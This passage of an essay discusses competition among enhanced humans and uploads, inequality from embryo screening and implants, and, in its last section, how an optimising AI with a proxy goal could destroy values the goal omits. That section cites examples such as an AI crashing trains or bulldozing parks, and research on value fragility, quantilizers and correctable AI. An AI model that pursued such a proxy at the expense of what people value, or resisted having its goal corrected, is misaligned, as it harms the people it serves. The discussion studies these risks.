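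A group's share of total wealth can shrink without the group becoming poorer. If the eudaemonic agents' holdings grew by 1% a year in the 2% case, they would have ten times their original wealth when the rivals caught up. Bostrom therefore distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It can gradually run out of resources and die out, or it can survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the world shrinks. He considers the second a disaster too, because the winners would use up matter and sunlight that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares mostly about existing people might accept that outcome if those people became ten times richer, but Bostrom doubts that the winners would respect the losers' property forever.

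### Traits that pay for themselves

The calculation assumes that the advantage never changes, that the two groups never join forces, and that the valued traits are only a disadvantage. Bostrom himself questions the second assumption, because the eudaemonic agents probably wouldn't all be on one side in a war over resources. Advanced minds might be able to prove their loyalty by letting allies scan their motives, and some eudaemonic agents could join the winning alliance on terms that protected them permanently. Laws could also slow the change by preventing theft.

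The most hopeful reply is that competition produced the valued traits in the first place. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* makes this case for a world of many competing AIs, and it applies equally to enhanced people. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight alone. Affection holds such groups together, anger leads members to punish cheats, and play and curiosity are ways of exploring. Fierce competition can also leave more than one kind of winner. Plankton compete intensely in a largely uniform ocean, yet they remain enormously varied, partly because a species that becomes common creates an opening for whatever can exploit it.

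Millidge says this kind of cooperation requires parties who have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. They also must not be able to work out exactly when cheating would benefit them, because people follow rules such as "don't steal" partly to avoid calculating every case. Enhancement could strengthen some of these conditions and destroy others. Better memories would make reputations last, but much greater intelligence would make the calculations easier, and no one would match the power of an upload with a million copies.

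One commenter on the talk objects that being friendly because it benefits you is different from caring about a friend, since people who are friendly for that reason will betray you as soon as it stops benefiting them. Another points out that humans cooperate well with each other but have treated other species badly. Millidge accepts that cooperation might not include humans, and says only that competition can produce good things. Competition could therefore preserve loyalty among the strong, but it does much less to support kindness towards people who can't return it, such as the unenhanced.

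Carlsmith suggests another way that what people value could survive competition. He distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things people value. When a parent hires a guard for her children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what she values. Likewise, a jazz lover could own machines that never rest and spend the profits on jazz. Carlsmith also discusses a "strategy-stealing assumption", which says that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources and differ only in how they finally use those resources. If this assumption held, good values would not be a disadvantage in the competition.

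It would fail against anyone who wants growth for its own sake. Suppose the jazz lover and her rival both earn 5% a year on their wealth, but she spends two-fifths of her income on enjoying life and he reinvests everything. Her wealth grows by 3% and his by 5%, which is almost the 2% gap in the table. She could put off all enjoyment until she had won, but until then she would live as he does. They also can't agree to slow down together, because he gets what he wants by growing and would gain little from a treaty. Two countries in an arms race have a reason to sign one because both would prefer fewer weapons.

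### Hanson's case for accepting it

The economist Robin Hanson expects much of the same competition but is far less troubled by it. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer. She agrees to be copied if the copy's wages would give it a life worth living, and the copy can borrow the money for its computer. Even if only a few lawyers think this way, they keep making copies until pay falls to the lowest wage any of them will accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers could then be copies of one woman. Gizmodo quotes Hanson as saying that the wage for each job would fall to about the cost of running the computer, plus a share of the training cost and whatever it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job.

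Values would also change, because uploads who find a short or hard life worth living would make more copies of themselves. Hanson is reassured by this, because it suggests that most uploads would be glad to be alive. Total wealth would rise too, so he thinks everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay them. He assumes that engineers can copy brains before they understand them well enough to change them much, so his uploads still have roughly human minds. If engineers later learned to take minds apart, Bostrom's first scenario would become possible.

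Hanson also denies that poor uploads would be like slaves. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's later book, he wrote that they would work long hours but need never be hungry, cold or ill, and could live in surroundings that would look luxurious to us. Another commenter replied that uploads who cared about their surroundings would lose to those who thought only about work. Hanson agreed that the surroundings couldn't be too distracting. On those terms, uploads could probably still have beautiful views, but they might not have time to enjoy them.

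His moral argument is that people reject their descendants too quickly. Foragers despised the lives of farmers, and farmers despised industrial life. He compares rejecting an upload society to disowning a child, and advises people to first study how its members would live and what they would be proud of. If people still reject it, he says he can't confidently tell them they are wrong. He adds in *AI is Acceleration* that descendants have always changed their values and eventually won most conflicts with their ancestors, and that people should expect the same of AIs.

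History only partly supports him. Farmers and factory workers changed their customs, but they still fell in love and told jokes. Their values could change a great deal while the traits people value survived, so history provides little evidence about a change that removes the traits themselves.

The economist Bryan Caplan asked Hanson to put numbers on his view and published the answers on Econlib (2016). On a scale from 0 to 10, Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which humans carry on without any AI until they die out naturally. He gave a 5 to reaching the age of uploads, and a 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later. Caplan was appalled that anyone could treat human extinction as a minor harm. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the whole future is worth a huge amount. His reply is consistent, but the same reasoning would make almost any atrocity look small compared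 with a large enough future.

### When nobody needs people

Similar pressures could arise without uploads. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and military service. Governments that live on oil revenue can more easily neglect their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies could do the same. This could happen without any AI seizing power, because managers and officials who kept humans in charge would lose ground to those who didn't.

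Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment that closely match Bostrom's two senses of losing. In the milder form, people grow richer but steadily lose influence. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever, yet remain marginal in the countries around them. In the severe form, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

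Enhancement could keep a government dependent on human workers, but only while they were worth hiring. If enhanced workers slowed down every team they joined, employers would eventually prefer teams without them. The government would also have little reason to serve people who weren't enhanced.

The change might be hard to notice. An upload who rented nearly all her thinking would still appear in the statistics as a person with a job. Kulveit and colleagues say it is an open research question how to tell technology that extends people's abilities from technology that displaces their influence. They suggest measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. For enhanced people, someone would have to measure the same thing for decisions inside a single mind.

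*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises scenarios of this kind, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would break that assumption. But if enhancement continued during the pause, enhanced people would still compete with each other, and those who gave up leisure or conscience might win.

### Bans, taxes and subsidies

Bostrom thinks that forbidding people to become the kind of agent that would win can help in particular cases but can't work alone. Error checking could stop accidental changes when a mind is copied, but new tendencies would still appear as people learn, grow or combine old abilities in new ways. To prevent that, the authorities would have to freeze society completely. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. No ethical policy could remove all of them, and given the growth figures,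 starting with only a few would help little.

A ban on outsourcing would also give up its benefits. Bostrom prefers to tax it and use the money to subsidise eudaemonic agents, so that people outsource only where the benefit is greatest. He doesn't want to eliminate every other kind of agent, because machines without feelings could do useful work and make everyone richer. The tax has to be large enough to cancel the rivals' advantage. Holding the shares at 99 to 1 would require an annual tax of about 2% of the rivals' holdings in the 2% case, which is within the range that governments have tried, and about half of their holdings in the doubling case.

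Bostrom doubts that people who value eudaemonic lives would pay enough for them voluntarily, without a tax. More productive rivals could rob these people, or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Their descendants might stop caring about such lives. And if a million people want such lives to exist in the distant future, hardly anyone contributes, because each can reason that one contribution makes no difference.

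A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* suggests that the law treat a person and all her copies as one citizen, with one vote and one basic income. She would have to support every copy from the same budget, which would stop her from swamping elections or bankrupting the welfare system by copying herself. But copies change as they live different lives, and some would want to leave the group. Other commenters asked who would protect a copy from the rest of its group, and what would stop efficient groups from taking other groups' resources.

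The more any of these rules costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it, and a country that adopts one alone falls behind. Kulveit and colleagues see the same weakness in their own proposals to limit AI and tax its revenue, and expect those measures to serve mostly as stopgaps.

### One power at the top

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control the process. If one country taxed outsourcing and its neighbour didn't, the neighbour would grow faster, and competition would shift from individuals to countries. A government that foresaw this might drop its tax long before it lost. A singleton would avoid this competition because it would have no neighbours. It could be a democratic world government, a lasting alliance, a dictator, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone upheld, and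 it could leave most of life unregulated.

Bostrom admits that a singleton would also raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime, and he leaves open whether anyone should work towards one now. Carlsmith compares its rulers to Cronus, the god who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him, because the rulers would have to stop some kinds of mind before those minds became powerful. He warns that supporters of central control tend to picture their favourite version of it, while the real one might be incompetent, stagnant or totalitarian. He still thinks the best futures need a good deal of restraint on competition.

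Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* raises the opposite objection, that a singleton couldn't last. It argues that minds and governments hold together mainly when they face resistance from outside. Without a rival, the army, cities and industries inside a world state would fight each other for power, destroying any values that didn't help a faction win. The article also cites theorems, such as Gödel's, that limit what a formal system can prove about itself. These don't show that a government must fall apart, since governments have never needed to prove their own stability to survive. The political argument is better, but it is based on human factions, which can't inspect each other's motives as uploads might.

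If Palladium is right, permanent tyranny and permanent protection from competition are both less likely. A singleton might last long enough to oppress people, then collapse and allow competition to start again.

A narrower agreement would carry less risk. Governments could keep their own laws and armies but jointly enforce one rule about who may copy a mind and who must support the copies. In Bostrom's terms, even this would be a minimal singleton if nobody could leave it. An advantage of 2% a year would give governments generations to negotiate. If the economy doubled every month, they would need to agree on the rule before the first upload copied itself.

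## Would enhancement divide people into unequal classes?

A treaty on copying minds might stop the most ruthless uploads from taking over the economy, but enhancement could still divide people into classes. Enhanced people could gain advantages over unenhanced people, and some could have much better upgrades than others. The companies or governments that control the technology could also gain power over everyone who depends on it. The same person can benefit from one of these divisions and be harmed by another. For example, a worker with an expensive implant might earn more than all her neighbours but still be under the power of its maker.

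### Who can afford it now

Companies already sell embryo screening, so it offers the earliest evidence. Nucleus Genomics, a New York firm, says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits such as height and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

*The practical guide to superbabies*, whose author joined the screening company Herasight while writing it, says most couples will spend between $55,000 and $150,000. A couple usually needs two to four rounds of IVF to produce enough embryos, at $14,000 to $40,000 a round, and the genetic tests cost extra. Cheaper options exist. Noema's *Optimized Offspring* reports that Orchid charges $2,500 to screen each embryo, and that Nucleus sells IVF and screening together for about $40,000. But most Americans pay for IVF themselves, because only 15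 states make insurers include it in maternity benefits, according to Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?*

Few children have been born through embryo scoring so far. In NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), the companies say they have scored embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and helped create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds. Americans have about 3.6 million babies a year, 100,000 of them through IVF.

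The parents have also bought only a few expected IQ points. If they had instead invested $100,000 at 5% a year above inflation, their child would have more than $400,000 at 30. For now, having rich parents probably helps a child more than any screening they can buy.

### How long a genetic lead would last

A genetic lead shrinks if the family does nothing to maintain it. Suppose screening raises a child's expected IQ by six points, all through genes she can pass on. She gives each of her own children half of her genes, so if their father is average, they inherit a lead of only three points. The lead grows if every generation uses screening, and much faster if people from screened families have children only with each other.

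| What the family does | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens once, partners from the general population | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Screens every time, partners from the general population | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Screens every time, partners from screened families | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |

*Expected lead in IQ points over unscreened families, assuming that each round of screening works as well as the last.*

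A lasting genetic class would therefore need families to keep paying for screening and to marry among themselves. People already tend to marry others with similar schooling and income, so this could happen without a ban on mixed marriages. But a 30-point gap would take more than a century to develop this way, and other families could start screening at any time. Iterated selection, which would fit many rounds of selection into one human generation, could produce a gap that large before other families could catch up.

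Parents with implants could pass on their advantage through money, even though children don't inherit the implants themselves. A lawyer whose implant doubled her income could buy the next model for herself and a first one for her son. This advantage would compound only if buying early left people better off than waiting. The first people to own mobile phones didn't become a ruling class, because everyone else soon bought better phones for less. Implants might follow that pattern if surgeons could replace them safely. Someone who wasn't enhanced as an embryo couldn't catch up this way.

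### Paying to stay in the same place

Suppose ten applicants compete for one university place, which goes to whoever scores highest on a test. Each family can pay $50,000 to raise its child's score by six points. If one family pays, its child may overtake several others, so the other nine pay too. The ranking is then the same as before, so the same child gets the place, but the families have spent $500,000 between them. If one family had refused to pay, its child would have fallen six points relative to the others.

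Economists call a university place a positional good because getting one depends on being ahead of other people. Much of the value of height is positional too. If every boy grew five centimetres taller, none would gain an advantage over the others, and their families would have the added expense of larger furniture.

Many people seem willing to use reproductive technology to give their children a competitive advantage. Al Majalla cites a 2023 survey in the journal *Science* in which 43% of respondents said they would use screening during IVF to improve a child's chances of getting into an elite university, if it were safe and free, and a third said they would use gene editing. But elite universities wouldn't have any more places. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) accuses the screening companies of pressing parents to help their children compete from the start of life.

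An enhancement is positional to the extent that its benefit would disappear if everybody had it. Protection from diabetes is hardly positional, and intelligence is only partly so. If everyone became more intelligent, patients would benefit from better medical research, and people who enjoy mathematics would enjoy understanding more of it. However, parents who pay for a higher IQ to give their child an advantage at school may be buying mostly the positional part of the benefit.

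### Better and worse upgrades

Screening companies already sell different grades of enhancement. Herasight's $50,000 standard package includes IQ, height and five years of updates. Its health-only package starts at $20,000 and leaves out IQ and height. A commenter on *The practical guide to superbabies*, who supports the technology, calls this a red flag. Once a laboratory has read an embryo's genome, calculating an IQ score should cost almost nothing, so the price gap probably doesn't reflect the cost of the work. The commenter accepts high prices for a new product but wants customers who buy the cheaper package to get at least an older version of the score.

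Timing would also create unequal classes. A child selected as an embryo using the best genetic score available in 2026 might be at a disadvantage compared with one selected using the best score in 2040, and her parents couldn't redo the selection. This makes it harder for the first enhanced families to stay on top, but it could leave each generation of enhanced people obsolete by middle age.

Son Hyun-joo (2026), a futurist writing in the Korean newspaper Hankyoreh, imagines a job interview in Seoul in 2050. Kim Cheol-su has a mathematics degree from the country's most prestigious university, but nobody asks about it. The interviewer reads out the model and speed of his brain chip, remarks that his empathy score is a little low, and asks whether he has skipped an update. Son argues that Korea's obsession with elite universities is unfair but at least lets a poor family hope to get ahead through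 hard work, and that this hope would disappear if ability were something people bought. The hope would survive better if chips became cheap, since Kim could then buy the same one as everybody else.

### Upgrades that need a supplier

The interviewer also asks Kim, who is enhanced but not in charge, to agree to a contract that would make money from his brain data. Son worries that a company able to send signals into workers' brains might be tempted to stimulate them before a deadline or calm them before job cuts.

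A supplier could exploit its customers without controlling their thoughts. Suppose the chip that handles language for Ruth, the translator, earns her an extra $20,000 a year. Rival companies compete for her business before the operation, but afterwards the company that made her chip can charge nearly $20,000 a year for updates. If the surgeons destroyed the tissue the chip replaced, she would pay far more to keep her ability to speak.

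Some patients have already lost support for their implants. Patient R had to give up her seizure-warning device because its maker ran out of money. In 2022, IEEE Spectrum reported that more than 350 blind people had retinal implants that their maker, Second Sight, had stopped supporting after running into financial trouble. These companies didn't set out to exploit anyone, but their patients still depended on them.

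This kind of dependence could last as long as the device did. Governments could weaken it by requiring manufacturers to use open standards, so that competitors could take over updates, and to set money aside for maintenance. Genetic enhancement avoids this problem, because no company can switch off a person's genes or charge her a subscription for them. Its suppliers have power earlier, when they decide which traits to score and what to show parents.

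### Who would go first

The first people to be enhanced would need to want enhancement as well as have the money for it, and the most eager might not be the people others would choose. A 2022 online survey asked 450 German-speaking adults, most of them university students, how willing they would be to improve their own thinking with each of five methods: drugs, weak electrical currents through the scalp, deep brain stimulation, genetic enhancement and mind uploading. People who accepted one method tended to accept the others, so the researchers combined the answers into one score.

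Compassionate and industrious people were less accepting of enhancement. People who valued power and achievement were more accepting, as were those who scored higher on the Dark Triad traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). All these links were small. Demographics, personality and values together explained 16.8% of the differences in acceptance. The Dark Triad traits didn't significantly improve the prediction beyond broader personality traits, perhaps because people who score high on the Dark Triad also tend to score low on compassion.

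Even a weak link between a dark trait and acceptance of enhancement could affect who is enhanced first. Suppose the correlation were 0.2. Of the people above average on the trait, 56% would be more accepting than average, compared with 44% of everyone else, a modest difference. But if the first buyers came from the most accepting 1%, they would average about half a standard deviation above the population on the trait.

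The survey can't show this would happen, because nobody in it had to pay, have an operation or explain the decision to their family. The average participant was 24, while Neuralink's first healthy customers might be wealthy people of 50. Participants were thinking about themselves, while people who screen embryos choose for a child. The customers NPR interviewed talked mostly about illness. Christian Ward, a tax accountant with type 1 diabetes, didn't want to pass it on. Max Reilly was afraid of Alzheimer's, though he and his wife also wanted the smartest children possible. A few interviews are weak evidence, but a screening company could provide better evidence by giving its customers the survey's personality questionnaire and publishing the results.

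### Would greatly enhanced people count for more?

A gap in ability would be far more dangerous if it came with a gap in moral status, which determines how others should treat a being for its own sake. Torturing a mouse for fun is wrong, so mice have some moral status, but most people accept medical experiments on mice that they would not accept on humans. If greatly enhanced people stood as far above ordinary humans in moral status as humans stand above mice, experiments on ordinary humans might be acceptable too.

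Buchanan argued in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that enhancement wouldn't divide people into classes of unequal moral status. He thinks full moral status depends on passing a threshold, such as being able to act for reasons and answer for one's actions. Someone who passes it by a wide margin doesn't count for more, just as a woman of 40 isn't more of an adult than a woman of 20. But he worries that enhanced people might mistakenly think they counted for more and ignore everyone else's rights.

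Agar replied in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013) that humans shouldn't expect to be able to describe a moral status higher than their own, just as a mouse can't understand what gives humans a higher status than mice. He thinks beings with such a status are possible, but that people shouldn't create them. Their existence might make it justifiable to sacrifice ordinary humans for some great benefit, and they would lose nothing by never existing.

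Buchanan's argument is stronger than Agar's when applied to any enhancement now in prospect. Einstein had no right to experiment on his slower neighbours, and neither would a person 50 IQ points above average. Agar's argument also extrapolates from very few steps, and the series could end with humans. But Buchanan needs to justify setting the threshold where nearly all adult humans pass it, and a vastly more capable being might suspect that humans had set it there to suit themselves. If powerful enhanced people decided they had a higher status, ordinary people would be in danger whether or not the claim was true.

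### Cheaper, public or open to all

Defenders of enhancement reply that expensive technologies usually get cheaper. David Sable, an investor and former fertility doctor quoted in Al Majalla, thinks the entire IVF process could fall to around $15,000, the price of a single cycle at the cheaper end today. Success rates could rise, and automation could cut labour costs. A commenter on *The practical guide to superbabies* found a Czech clinic that already lists IVF for about 3,300 euros. Genetic scores could get cheaper even faster, because a company can copy its software for almost nothing.

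Governments could also pay for IVF. At Sable's price, covering every American birth would cost about $54 billion a year, not including genetic tests, or roughly 1% of what the country spends on health care. But women would still have to take hormones and have their eggs removed, which NPR describes as gruelling and risky. Some parents would refuse for moral reasons, and their children would grow up unenhanced without having had a choice. A government might also end up funding a competition that nobody could win, so it would do better to start with screening for serious diseases.

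Benson-Tilsen argues that societies normally rely on a moral majority to restrain a deviant few, as when most people want nobody to build AGI and a small number try anyway. If only a few people have a technology that makes them more capable, those who want to escape society's rules might acquire it, or those who already have it might start to ignore the rules. Giving it to everyone would make the majority better at restraining the few, and perhaps wiser about what to forbid.

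This is a good reason to prefer wide access to narrow access, but it doesn't show that wide access is safe. Ten thousand slightly smarter inspectors may still miss one much smarter criminal, particularly if causing harm is easier than preventing it. The argument also holds only if access widens early enough. If prices took 20 years to fall, the first enhanced children would be adults before most families could afford to have an enhanced child.

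### An early group with power

Benson-Tilsen himself warns that a close community of early enhanced people could concentrate power as well as share mistakes. The community wouldn't have to be large. Suppose a programme produced 1,000 American children a year with an average IQ of 145 and the usual spread. About 160 of them would have IQs above 160, compared with only about 110 of the other 3.6 million children born that year, assuming a bell curve. The programme would account for fewer than one in 3,000 births but most of the children with IQs above 160.

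Those 160 people wouldn't automatically rule anyone. The cleverest people alive today mostly don't hold power, and a president or a general needs allies, patience and luck as well as intelligence. Unenhanced people would still have nearly all the votes and property. To overcome that, the enhanced would have to act together, and they might disagree about politics as much as anyone else.

The way other people treat enhanced children could make them more united. If the children went to special schools, worked for the company that created them, and met with suspicion everywhere else, they would have good reason to trust mainly each other. They would have less reason if they came from competing clinics and grew up in ordinary schools in several countries. The worst case would be a government that kept the programme secret and raised the children to serve the state, because that would combine narrow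 access with deliberate training in loyalty.

Wide access therefore seems the better policy, provided it comes soon after the first births. A long period of exclusive use would give Benson-Tilsen's deviant few their best opportunity, and later price cuts might not undo what they had gained. Someone who had spent 20 years gaining control of a bank or a ministry wouldn't lose it just because younger people became equally able.

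### The law in 2026

Britain allows clinics to test embryos for serious inherited conditions that its fertility regulator has approved. It bans choosing embryos by polygenic score, and Al Majalla notes that many other countries have similar restrictions. The United States has no federal law against selecting embryos for intelligence. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all, because the evidence doesn't support its accuracy, safety or clinical value, but companies can legally ignore this guidance. A February 2026 opinion article in Live Science calls for American regulation, arguing that screening for conditions such as schizophrenia could lead to selection for intelligence, athleticism or skin tone.

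National bans on screening are hard to enforce. Herasight's *ImputePGTA* describes a way to reconstruct an embryo's genome from its parents' DNA and the results of a routine chromosome test, so that couples around the world can get scores through their local clinic. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that some British patients had used data protection law to obtain their embryos' raw data and sent it abroad for analysis. Bans that people can avoid in this way make enhancement rarer, but also reserve it for those with the money and confidence to avoid them.

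The law on germline editing, which changes genes that later generations will inherit, is much stricter. A 2020 review of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted the practice. China made it a crime in 2021, three years after the scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies. The United States has in effect banned it since 2016, because Congress bars the country's drug regulator from considering applications.

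Companies are preparing for that to change. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York startup that wants to repair disease-causing genes in embryos and is testing its method on cells. If it succeeds, legislators will have to decide whether to permit only repairs or enhancements as well. Screening for disease is difficult to allow without also allowing screening for IQ, because a single reading of the genome can be used to predict both. Editing, however, requires changing particular genes, so a regulator could check a list of the changes.

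## Could an optimising AI destroy what enhanced humans value?

An optimising AI searches for whatever scores highest on a fixed goal. That goal is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a strong enough search can destroy what the proxy leaves out. Even if a regulator checked every edit to an embryo's genes, the child could still grow up in a world run by an AI with the wrong goal.

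Suppose a city tells an AI to make ambulance journeys as short as possible and mentions nothing else. At first the AI improves routes and traffic lights, and nearly everyone gains. Once those improvements run out, it can save a few more seconds by replacing a park with a road. The park takes up land and does nothing to shorten journeys, so the AI has a reason to replace it even if it doesn't dislike parks.

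*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, resources are limited and the AI's goal includes only some of the things people care about. If the AI's search settles on a final state, everything the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If any of those things were above that level, the AI could still trade some of it for more of something the goal includes, so the search wouldn't be over.

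### A mind without boredom

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* makes the best-known case that human values are vulnerable to such omissions. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, by which he means the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find the single best experience, perhaps an evening with friends and music, and replay it forever because it would have no reason to try anything else.

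Yudkowsky gives two more examples. One mind values the feelings of making a discovery or helping a friend but doesn't care whether they match anything real, so it has the feelings without discovering anything or helping anyone. Another makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks leaving out a single value would make the future worthless in some cases, but not all. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities.

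One objection is that boredom is useful, so any intelligent agent would have it. A diner who always ordered the first dish she tried would miss better ones. Yudkowsky answers that this justifies only a limited amount of exploration. If the diner were going to eat at the same restaurant a thousand times, she could try the whole menu first and then order the best dish every time. Most people would hate that, because they want variety even when it no longer leads to anything better. An AI that explored only to raise its score would stop once exploring no longer raised it.

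In comments on the essay, collected in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, Yudkowsky guessed how likely other minds are to share these traits. He thought an evolved alien species was moderately likely to have human-style boredom but unlikely to have a sense of humour. He thought an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible was unlikely to have either.

### Products and sums

If an AI's goal omits one thing people value, how much is lost depends on how the things they value combine. Suppose someone has ten units of time to split between friendship and music. If the value of her life is the product of the two, the best split is five units each, which gives 25. An AI that maximised only music would give it all ten units, giving 10 × 0 = 0. If the value is the sum, every split gives ten, so she loses nothing.

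| Units for music | Units for friendship | Value as a product | Value as a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The product column also shows why strong optimisation is more dangerous than weak optimisation. Moving the first unit from friendship to music lowers the product by one point, but moving the last lowers it by nine. People who watched the early results might conclude the goal was safe.

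If total value is the sum of several goods, an AI can sacrifice one good for another without lowering the total only if each unit lost adds at least a full unit of the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content to users, where total value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, so each further increase in revenue requires a larger sacrifice of the other goods. The total is highest, at 20, with five units of each. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, and the other two fall to zero, the total is about 14.1, a serious but partial loss of 29%. The loss can be much larger if an omitted good can fall far below zero, as well-being does when people suffer.

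Human values probably combine in both ways. Consciousness behaves like a factor in a product, since on most views a friendship is worth nothing if neither friend feels anything. Humour seems more like a term in a sum, since a world with love and music but no jokes would be poorer, but few people would call it worthless. Boredom is harder to place, because someone who simply adds up happiness would value the billionth perfect evening as much as the first and wouldn't share Yudkowsky's horror at the repetition.

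Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that the value of the whole future may be closer to a product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, than to a sum. Its simplest model gives each factor a random score between 0 and 1. The expected value is half the maximum with one factor, but about 3% with five (0.5⁵). A future that scored 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth would have 5% of the maximum value, although its average score would be 0.81.

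A future worth 3% of the maximum could still be good. Forethought compares futures with the best that humanity could achieve, perhaps across billions of galaxies, and accepts that some futures that fall far short would be wonderful. Someone who mainly wants present values to survive can accept a much lower standard. The model's scores are also random, as if nobody were trying to reach a good future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them.

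### How close is close enough?

In *but exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace questions the fragility argument. Someone who tried to describe a face from scratch might forget the nostrils, but a machine-learning system trained on many faces makes subtler mistakes, and most of the faces it produces look right. Likewise, an AI that had learned about human flourishing from many examples would be unlikely to leave out consciousness. Grace doesn't expect its values to match human ones exactly, but she doubts that a small difference would destroy everything.

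Her analogy works best for an AI that produces typical examples, whereas an optimising AI looks for the highest-scoring one. If it searched for the image that a face detector rated highest, it might find a pattern that exploited the detector's mistakes and looked nothing like a face. A commenter on Grace's post expects any maximiser to find similar mistakes in its model of human morality.

The danger depends partly on how large the proxy's rare errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The option with the highest score will usually be a good one if the proxy makes only modest errors, but if it occasionally makes enormous ones, the top option is likely to be one it has badly overrated, and further optimisation becomes useless or even harmful.

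*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI can choose the worst outcome because it misjudges that outcome alone. In one example, an AI controls a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight and would accept one turning. The worst outcome is both turning, because the trains would crash. The AI agrees with people about three of the four outcomes but gives the crash its highest score, so it crashes the trains. With a million possible outcomes, an AI could agree with people about all but one and still choose the worst, unless people regarded some outcomes as perfect.

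Even a goal that includes everything people care about can fail if the weights are wrong. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant AI whose goal includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It could still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

These results prove that disastrous proxies exist, but not that AI training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe one of the proxies in their proofs as not particularly natural. They suggest designs that optimise less hard, such as a quantilizer, which chooses at random from a top share of actions instead of always taking the best. Suppose that, out of a million possible actions, the proxy wrongly ranks a disastrous one first. A maximiser always takes it, while a quantilizer that draws evenly from the top 1% takes it on average once in 10,000 choices. The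 quantilizer gives up some performance to reduce the risk, and it would still be dangerous if it made 10,000 such choices a day.

Another objection is that one goal can dominate the future only if one AI gains an overwhelming advantage. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay expects competition between many agents to produce a more interesting world. That may be right, but competition could also remove the traits people value. Hanson, who also rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion, asked whether the universe had just been lucky to produce human values. Yudkowsky replied that people judge evolution's results by the values evolution gave them, so the results are bound to look lucky.

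### A separate AI

If enhanced people can't keep pace with AI, a separate AI could outmatch them as it would anyone else. Making people more intelligent doesn't change the AI's goal. If that goal leaves out music, a woman with an IQ of 180 could still lose music unless she noticed the problem early and had the power to correct it.

Grace thinks much depends on whether people can correct AI faster than its influence grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion from a model in which people can keep benefiting from an AI with an incomplete goal if they regularly replace the goal with one that covers what matters most at that moment. This works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react, doesn't waste resources, and lets them replace its goal. Enhanced people might spot omissions sooner, which would help, but they would still need an AI that accepted correction,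 and making one is a large part of alignment.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, suggest limiting the AI's capability instead. They point out that a humanoid robot acting at random would probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed goal about outcomes tends to lead to catastrophe once an AI is capable enough, but that the right limit on its capability can make the results valuable. Altman has said that limits on AI could rise as human capabilities grow. By the paper's reasoning, raising them would be safe only if people used their extra ability to write better goals or correct bad ones.

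Enhancement could also make it harder to write a good goal for an AI. A goal fixed in 2030 would describe what people valued in 2030. Bostrom imagines a 170-year-old who plays a game that uses faculties nobody has today, so no list of valued things written now could include it. An AI that kept optimising for the old list might take away the goods that enhancement had made possible.

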